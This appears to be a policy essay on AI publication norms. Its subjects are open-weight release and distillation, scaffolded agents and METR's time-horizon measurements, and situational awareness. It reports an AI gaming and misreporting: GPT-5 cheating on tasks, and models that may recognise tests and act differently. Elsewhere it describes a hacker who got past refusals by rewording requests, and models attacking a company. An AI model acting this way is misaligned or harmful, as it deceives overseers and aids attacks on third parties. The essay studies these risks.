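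EleutherAI added that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. But the volunteers' largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told the US Senate that three of the group's models had each been the largest open-source language model when released. This suggests that nobody else was about to publish equivalent models.

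EleutherAI had a better argument, which was that releasing the weights would help safety research. It thought that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be a larger version of the same design as GPT-3, in which case lessons from GPT-3-like models would carry over. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had already been in use without causing a catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived. Virologists who made a new virus had no similar record of safe use to rely on. Safety researchers did go on to use EleutherAI's models, so the premise that the release would serve a protective purpose was at least partly correct.

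Sharing models privately with selected researchers was a safer way to do some of this research. In 2019 OpenAI let four research organisations study the full GPT-2 before its public release, and drafted a legal agreement for sharing models. But such agreements let the developer choose who does the research, and EleutherAI particularly wanted to help researchers with little money or influence.

EleutherAI also said it would not release the weights of a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. This limit set it apart from people who favour releasing everything. But a quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI did not say how it would decide about models between those sizes.

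Leahy went on to found Conjecture, an AI safety company that keeps its models and research private by default. Critics accused him of jumping from one extreme to the other without new evidence. He replied that EleutherAI had never released everything, had withheld some discoveries as too risky, and had avoided releasing anything more capable than the best existing models. By this account, his view of GPT-3-sized models had not changed, but at Conjecture the burden of justification had shifted to whoever wanted to publish. His work at EleutherAI is harder to reconcile with his decision in 2019 to withhold a harmless model for the sake of the norm. He is now US executive director of ControlAI, where he works on policies to address the threat from superintelligent AI.

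### How much does publication speed up other developers?

EleutherAI's 99% figure was a guess. A researcher who studied nine GPT-3-like models in 2022 made more detailed guesses about how publication had affected, or would have affected, two later projects, GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta's OPT-175B.

| Material from GPT-3 or similar work | Project | Time saved by having it | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
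| Training code, withheld | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Training code, withheld | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, mostly withheld | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| Training settings, published | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |

The published settings mattered because finding good ones takes expensive trial and error. The researcher estimated that having them saved 8% of the computing cost of replicating GPT-3, or about $440,000, with a 90% interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

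These are one person's judgements, and the wide intervals reflect that. They suggest that the independence premise was wrong by weeks or months, at least for the material in the table. Withholding the code delayed the volunteers more than it delayed Meta, which had more engineers and experience. But the delays were similar as a share of each project's length. Two months is about a seventh of the 14 months that EleutherAI's volunteers spent, mostly part-time, and two weeks is a bit under a fifth of the 11 weeks that Meta's project log covers.

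The table leaves out the effect of announcing that GPT-3 worked, which EleutherAI thought accounted for nearly everything. It also covers only people who were building models, whereas someone who just wants to use one avoids the entire cost of training if they can download the finished weights.

EleutherAI's releases probably had little effect on developers at the frontier. The same researcher was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more after the original model would speed up the leading companies by no more than a month. That supports Leahy's defence that EleutherAI had not advanced the frontier.

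### How far behind are open models now?

By 2026 the best open models came from Chinese companies, and hacking was the capability that worried governments most. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far these models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open model roughly matches and counting the months between their releases.

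AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other was a set of attacks on a simulated company network. The main attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and involves about 20 computers, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten attempts.

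| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's main estimate is that GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag.

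The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for V4-Pro being weaker. Safeguards did little to stop the testers, who asked again when V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

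Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models, whose safeguards the testers had turned off to measure their full ability. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them.

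| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it access to their networks. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

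Neither institute had yet seen an open model match Claude Mythos Preview, the closed Anthropic model that had made a large jump in hacking ability in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 had matched it, which would put the lag at roughly five months. Lambert writes about open models, says he is not a security expert, and did not run a controlled test. Still, that lag falls within AISI's range, even though AISI had warned that its July figures might not predict jumps of this kind.

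### Did the open models learn from the closed ones?

A five-month lag looks like good evidence for the premise that a dangerous capability will emerge anyway, but much weaker evidence if the open models caught up by distillation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese company would need 18 months to reach some capability through its own research, but only five if it can train on an American model's answers. Observers will measure a lag of five months. If the American company then says that the capability would have been public within five months anyway, it is ignoring the effect of its own release. If it had held the model back, the capability would have taken 13 months longer. The lag shows how long the follower would have needed on its own only if the follower learned nothing from the leader.

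Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the test results fit the accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so anyone who trained a model on Fable's answers would have collected many examples of ordinary programming and very few of hacking.

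The pattern has other explanations. Moonshot may have put little effort into security skills or found them harder to train. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, it also weakens the theory, because an open model reached the frontier of hacking within months even though Anthropic's filters should have kept most hacking material from its developers. They probably either did much of the work on hacking skills themselves or found that hacking ability largely follows from general programming skill.

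Distillation seems to be common, whatever happened with Kimi K3. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes an October report by Anthropic of attempts to extract its models' abilities through huge numbers of requests. Anthropic's responses included stopping users from editing conversation history, which had helped them draw out a model's reasoning. If such measures work, the lag should grow, which would be the best evidence yet of how much the followers had depended on the leaders.

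Developers learn something from a leader's release even if they never copy it. GPT-3's imitators knew that a bigger model would work, much as Soviet physicists knew after the Bravo test that a better bomb design existed. Developers working without that knowledge would therefore probably take longer to reach the same capability than the measured lag between leader and followers, though nobody has shown how much longer.

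### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling access. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users, but it can't do any of this once it releases the weights and people run the model on their own computers. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can usually train it to comply.

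Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with earlier kinds of safeguard, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

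Releasing filtered models is a promising, safer route for biology. Researchers could get the weights they need to study a model's internals without everyone also getting a model that can teach them to make pathogens. The approach has a large gap, though, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. They were also far smaller than the models that governments worry about in 2026.

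Filtering would probably work less well against hacking. Knowledge about a particular pathogen is fairly separate from the rest of biology, but a model that can find and fix bugs has most of the skills needed to exploit them. Filtering also protects the public only if every developer of a capable open model does it, and a single unfiltered release would undo much of the benefit.

### Is restriction futile?

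On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

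Two weeks into the shutdown, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made the most thorough case that restriction is pointless. Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and advised governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. His main example was a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled and gave only vague instructions. The models flagged a total of ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request and insisting that he had permission. Uren argues that an attack and an authorised security test look the same unless one knows who is asking.

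That example weakens the case for relying on closed models' safeguards, and so makes publishing weights look less reckless by comparison. But delay can still help, because governments and companies need time to tighten their security. Uren wants them to do this, though he admits it will be "a heavy lift", and AISI recommends much the same. Keeping a dangerous model closed for another five months would help even if everyone had it in the sixth.

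The most capable open models are also some way from running on a desktop computer. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that running them at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. More importantly, he points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and has so far chosen not to. The releases win China goodwill and customers, and they undercut expensive American rivals. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping endorsed openness but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks that Beijing has not settled how to balance the two, and that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead it to restrict releases. If he is right, the next powerful open model is far from inevitable, because its release depends partly on a decision that a few officials could reverse.

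In early October, Lambert argued that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had by then been public for over a month, and he could see little change. He reconsidered on 30 October, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities. He largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and decided that "fine" was too mild a word for an expensive and turbulent period for the software industry. He still expected people to muddle through, partly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

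Even if GLM-5.3 has done little harm, that is poor evidence of how much harm a leak in April would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had known for about five months what such models could do and had been using them to fix flaws. The leak Lambert imagines would have removed that preparation time. The quiet weeks in September could mean either that open models of this kind are fairly harmless or that the delay worked.

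That same summer, the dispute came to centre on Chinese models. According to a commentary in Lawfare, some American officials proposed restricting them in retaliation for distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". On 24 July Microsoft organised a letter defending open weights. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The letter says that open models make advanced AI cheaper and more adaptable and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on (Microsoft, 2026).

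Supporters of open weights also argue from inevitability. *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up their position as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", meaning that bad people will get open models regardless, so good people should have them for defence. This argument has some merit. When OpenAI models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff used open models to help fend them off. Just Security published a version about rival countries, arguing that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

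That may well be right, but it is mainly an argument about market share and influence. It supports publishing an American model that is no more capable than what people can already download, since this adds little danger. A company that wants to publish the most capable open model can't use this defence, because no Chinese company has yet released an equivalent.

There are options between banning open models and leaving them alone. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks. For open models, this duty would have to apply before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report that looks for a middle path, stresses that nobody can recall a model afterwards.

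Export controls have the same limit. A US rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out, so it did not cover the most widely available models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates come before publication: the advanced chips developers need for training, and access to the closed models they might distil.

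Chips are the more promising of the two because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. But chip controls may also have encouraged open releases. Webster observes that Chinese companies don't have enough chips to serve all their users while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets customers run the models on their own hardware. Enforcement is also uneven. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

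By mid-October Washington had neither blacklisted the Chinese developers nor adopted a general policy on distillation. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said the United States faced a choice between bargaining with China over American controls and enforcing them firmly on chips and computing power, and that something in between was most likely.

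## Software that turns language models into agents

People who can't train or modify a model can still make it more capable by writing better software around it. In July 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that progress on such software might be fairly safe, and that neglecting it could make later progress more sudden.

### How scaffolding works

On its own, a language model only produces text. It can write a command to delete a file, but the file isn't deleted until another program runs the command. Scaffolding is software that sends the model a prompt, carries out the actions specified in its output, and sends back the results. A model used this way is called a language model agent.

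Suppose an online bookshop charges £19 instead of £18 for two £10 books with a 10% discount. The owner asks an agent to fix the fault.

1. The scaffolding sends the model the owner's request, a list of tools (such as reading a file or running the shop's tests) and the format for requesting one.
2. The model writes that it should first reproduce the fault, and asks to run the tests.
3. The scaffolding runs them and adds the results to the text. One test has failed, with a total of £19 instead of £18.
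4. The model reads the longer text, reasons that the discount may apply to only one book, and asks for the file that calculates discounts.
5. The scaffolding supplies the file. The model finds the faulty line and writes a replacement, which the scaffolding saves before running the tests again.
6. Every test passes, the model declares the task finished, and the scaffolding stops.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The model can use what it did in step 2 only because the scaffolding includes a record of that step in the next prompt. In step 4, the model writes out its reasoning before acting, a process researchers call chain of thought.

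A longer task may produce more text than the model can take in at once. The scaffolding can then prompt the model to summarize the text, or give part of the job to a second copy of the model with its own instructions. It can also make the agent wait for a person's approval before doing anything risky. Bad scaffolding limits what a good model can do. If a bug cuts off the end of the owner's request, for instance, the agent will probably fail.

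### The first agents and the people testing them

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, a free program called AutoGPT let users give the model a goal and have it set its own subtasks. Somebody used it to make ChaosGPT, an agent with the goal of destroying humanity. These early agents were popular even though they seldom finished anything difficult. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft by writing code, did much better. Its developers removed parts of the scaffolding one at a time and found that it performed worse without several of them.

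ARC Evals, a team that later became the independent organisation METR, was testing whether models such as GPT-4 and Claude could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. It had to build agents to find out, because a model that looks harmless in chat may be dangerous when given tools. The team also had to decide how much to publish. A detailed account of what agents could and couldn't do would warn the public, but it would also help people build better agents. When the team described some of its work around the beginning of August, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents.

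Christiano, who had founded the team's parent organisation, wrote up his view at the team's request. He wanted evaluators to publish their tasks, results and frank discussions of agents' strengths and weaknesses. He was even willing to publish small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano gave two reasons for publishing, and thought either was enough. The first was that people handle AI better when they know what it can do. The second was that even if publication sped up work on agents, the speedup would do little harm and might do some good.

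Christiano called these agents "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems", because people can read and understand the steps they take. At each step the model predicts what a sensible person would do next, so it is unlikely to choose something that most people would find unacceptable. Developers also don't have to turn the goal into a score, which avoids reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Good scaffolding also lets a weaker model do the work of a stronger one, and Christiano expected weaker models to be easier to oversee and less likely to deceive their developers.

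Christiano also worried about an overhang of unused potential. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a little extra money later could suddenly make existing models much more capable. He compared this to "dry tinder". Early work on agents would use up the easy improvements, leaving fewer for a later rush of investment.

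It was fairly safe to assume that agent software would emerge anyway. Christiano pointed out that several people independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release, and that developers invented tools like AutoGPT more than once. He expected companies to look for better agents whatever safety researchers did.

But he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a safety strategy, because companies would make the same improvements anyway and a safety researcher's effort would achieve little. He was ambivalent about the net effect of building agents faster, though he tentatively guessed it was positive. He claimed that the acceleration caused by publishing was less harmful than it seemed.

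### A day now and a day later

Christiano put rough numbers on the overhang. If work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now, it also uses up easy improvements, which slows later progress and gives us back *c* days. If each later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the net gain, in days at today's value, is *cv* − 1.

He guessed that *c* was 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He put *v* at about 2 because he expected far more technical work on safety, and a stronger response from governments, once AI was visibly powerful. Those guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration does neither good nor harm.

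| Days returned (*c*) | Later days worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At *v* = 2, his range for *c* gives results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He leaned towards a positive result because he thought later days might be worth much more than double, especially for policy. The last column shows how much difference a higher value makes.

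Christiano reckoned that *c* averages zero across all kinds of progress, because if all AI research moved forward by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly one day sooner and no time would be regained. It is above zero for neglected work, which can expand easily later, and below zero for work that already attracts heavy investment. He put it well below zero for computer chips.

A reader objected that early work on agents also teaches people how to build them, so developers will get more out of stronger models as soon as those models arrive. That would lower *c*, perhaps below zero. Christiano had anticipated the idea that acceleration builds momentum and thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite, but he didn't set out the evidence.

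*c* and *v* also depend on each other. We get the time back when investors would otherwise have discovered agents. If they would have done so within a year, *c* might be high, but a day in 2024 was probably not worth twice as much as a day in 2023. For *v* to be large, investors would have to neglect agents until AI is much more powerful, but Christiano himself expected commercial interest to grow quickly.

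A high *v* also depends on the premise of protective use, since extra days are worth more only if people act during them. Another critic of capability testing doubted that premise, arguing that nobody had a workable plan for responding once tests revealed a dangerous capability.

### Would training replace the readable steps?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that publishing information about capabilities was probably good, but thought Christiano was wrong about how agents would develop. He said that AutoGPT didn't work and that he knew of hardly any task where splitting the job into subtasks beat a well-written prompt. He expected companies to use reinforcement learning instead, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. An agent trained end to end this way could do more of its planning internally, where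 nobody can read it. Habryka considered this one of the least safe ways to build agents, and also the fastest.

Christiano replied that models were already doing their most useful work through readable steps. He offered to bet that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its answers with chain of thought would widen, and that the added benefit of using tools would also grow. He gave a 50% chance that splitting up tasks would help about as much as chain of thought. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy".

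He accepted training, but wanted developers to reward each step that an overseer judged sensible, whether or not the plan worked. Compared with rewarding results, this gives a model less incentive to find a clever trick that nobody understands.

Other supporters of scaffolded agents saw a danger in combining the two methods. If a model's goals come from training, its written reasoning may no longer reveal them, and it may even have an incentive to misrepresent what it is doing.

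A commenter suggested setting most of this aside and asking what people would build anyway. If somebody is about to release ChaosGPT, testing a similar agent first under controlled conditions is clearly worthwhile, whoever is right about readable steps. Building a better ChaosGPT than anyone else would have made, or building one much sooner, is probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance exactly what others will try, and warned that every major company could end up building something because it expects the rest to. An evaluator can use this test to consider whether a particular agent would exist by a particular date anyway, which is much more useful than a general prediction that agents are coming.

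### What made agents better

Training turned out to matter far more than Christiano had guessed. In late 2024 companies began releasing reasoning models, which are trained heavily with reinforcement learning and write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures of ability, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth, a set of coding problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, but there was only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

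Epoch AI could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computing power for each answer, because all three came in the same few months. Better scaffolding is unlikely to explain most of the gain, though. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR tested most models with the same scaffolding, so the improvement in its results must come mainly from the models.

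In a 2025 debate about METR's work, one participant pointed out that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems in SWE-bench with scaffolding that provided only a command line, and 74% with more elaborate scaffolding. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software faults. The gain is useful but small compared with the difference between successive models. The command line is also scaffolding, though, and without it the model could not have run anything.

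Elaborate scaffolding may matter more outside coding. Anthropic let a model run a small shop. The model did it badly, and Anthropic attributed many of its mistakes to a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. Companies have put much less work into agents for jobs like that than into coding agents, so some of the overhang Christiano described may remain.

Habryka was therefore right about where most of the improvement would come from. He was less accurate about what would happen to the steps, because reasoning models write out more of them than earlier models did and still act through scaffolding. Christiano's prediction that chain of thought would increase its advantage over immediate answers also looks correct, because training mostly improved the written reasoning instead of replacing it.

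But it doesn't seem to be the kind of training Christiano wanted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. This suggests companies have mostly rewarded results. The agents that arrived therefore differ from those of 2023 on the point that mattered most to his safety argument, so likeness is the weakest premise in this case.

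### Can people still read the reasoning?

Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became a serious problem, but by August 2025 that already looked doubtful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

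This result is evidence both for and against Christiano's view. The agents cheated, but people found out partly because they could read the agents' reasoning. However, the evidence covers one model from 2025, and a reviewer can catch only what the model writes down.

Habryka expected written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to what a model was doing, and later cited odd passages in the reasoning of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an early sign. A critic answered that models are bad at combining several facts without writing anything down, so they still have to write out their reasoning on hard problems. Habryka replied that models usually answer difficult questions correctly even when made to respond immediately, and need written reasoning only at the limit of their ability. Christiano had said something similar in 2023. If they are right, people can read a model's reasoning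 on the hardest tasks it can do, but the range of tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning keeps growing.

### How quickly task lengths grew

METR measures agents by their 50% time horizon. It times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster.

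*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put later growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days.

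Forecasters struggled to keep up with AI progress. In January, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and Cotra predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a forecast revisited in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because it had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. It added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

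The speed of growth is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked.

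Agents do much worse on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Agents have improved very quickly at tasks with clear, checkable answers, the same tasks that suit reinforcement learning.

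### Did early work on agents slow later progress?

Nobody has shown that working on agents slowed later progress. Progress has sped up since 2023, but this doesn't refute Christiano, who predicted only that it would be slower than if people had neglected agents. We can't observe what would have happened in that case, so we have to look for signs that developers were running out of easy improvements.

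METR studied AI research at Anthropic in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. AI doing research itself probably caused most of the speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of it to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

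The one-off jump that came with reasoning models suggests a large overhang in 2023, but in training rather than in agent software. People who spent that year improving AutoGPT did little to use it up. Companies used it up later, perhaps fairly gradually, since ryan_greenblatt found no very large jumps in 2025 despite a big increase in reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. That would support the general idea of an overhang, but METR's findings at Anthropic show no sign of a slowdown yet.

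For scaffolding alone, *c* was therefore probably below Christiano's guess of 0.5. If *c* was 0.2 and later days were worth twice as much, each day of acceleration would have meant a net loss of 0.6 of a day. The total loss was probably still small, because if scaffolding contributed little to progress, early work on it can't have brought powerful AI forward by much.

### Do public evaluations make agents better?

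Christiano also had a reason for publishing that did not depend on the overhang. He guessed that sharing information about capabilities did five to ten times as much good as harm. The people pushing hardest for faster progress already knew what models could do, but governments and the public did not. Companies that underestimated their own models might also neglect security or wrongly assume that a model couldn't tell a test from real use.

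Critics have continued to argue that public testing of agents advances the capabilities it is supposed to monitor. In the 2025 debate, one critic argued that if METR's agents are worse than those that companies will soon build, its results create false confidence, and if they are as good, METR is doing the companies' development work in public.

The main reply was that METR's contribution is too small to matter. METR had worked hard to get better results on its own tasks, and its agents beat many commercial ones of the time, but the gains were smaller than those from waiting six months for companies to train better models. By the same reasoning, METR's results were not far below what the best scaffolding could have achieved, which also answers the charge of false confidence, at least for coding.

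The reply is less convincing for other kinds of work, where better scaffolding might still make a large difference. It also deals only with the technical help that evaluators give. METR's famous chart of time horizons may have attracted investment as well as concern. Christiano thought extra excitement would add little, because investment was already growing fast and running into shortages of chips and trained staff. That is plausible, but he called his ratio of five or ten to one a "wild guess", and nobody seems to have measured either side of it since.

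Evaluators can reduce the risk without keeping everything secret. METR has suggested that when an agent fails because of a problem that others could easily fix, testers may count the attempt as a success. They then learn roughly what the model could do, without building the better agent themselves. Another proposal was to publish the tests but not the best agents. A third, meant to stop companies competing for the top score, was to publish only the best result on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals had done something similar in 2023 by reporting how many of its agents completed each task.

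By 2026 companies were also deciding what the public could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say which of them depended on the missing material. Outsiders were therefore warned that AI research was speeding up, but they didn't get most of the evidence they would need to check that warning. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but it has a commercial reason to keep its methods from rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

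## Situational awareness in AI systems

METR caught GPT-5 cheating partly because it could read the model's reasoning, and reasoning like this sometimes includes a guess that the task is a test. Such a guess is an example of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. A highly aware model would know that it is a language model, roughly how its developer trained it, and whether it is probably helping a customer or taking a test.

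Some AI safety researchers expect ordinary training to produce situational awareness even if nobody aims for it. If they are right, the capability would emerge from the developer's own work, so the argument that it is inevitable doesn't depend on a rival or a natural process producing it.

### Why training might produce it

In the talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra gives two reasons to expect situational awareness in future models. First, a model learns by predicting text and earning rewards, and it can do both better if it understands where the text and the rewards come from. For example, a model should get better grades if it knows that people will grade its answers and what those people like. Second, developers want their models to have information about themselves. A model that knows its training ended in 2022 can say that it has no information about 2023,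 which is more useful than making something up.

Agents especially need to know their own abilities and limits. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, an alignment researcher, argues that a system can hardly make complicated plans without this knowledge. For example, an agent that can only send email will plan badly if it believes it can phone a supplier.

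### Why it makes test results less trustworthy

Companies rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and they assume it will behave the same way in use. But a model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could make test results wrong in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

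Cotra describes a hypothetical result that would look encouraging, in which larger models need fewer and fewer examples of good behaviour before they pass a safety test. The scores would be the same whether the models were naturally inclined to behave well or just quicker to work out what the testers want.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised that it was being tested.

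### How well do models recognise their situation?

Evans and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset to measure the trait. An early version from 2023, described in *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, tested whether models could identify how they could influence the world. It also tested whether they could tell which stage of a model's lifecycle a text came from, such as training, testing or public use. Only the most capable models did better than chance.

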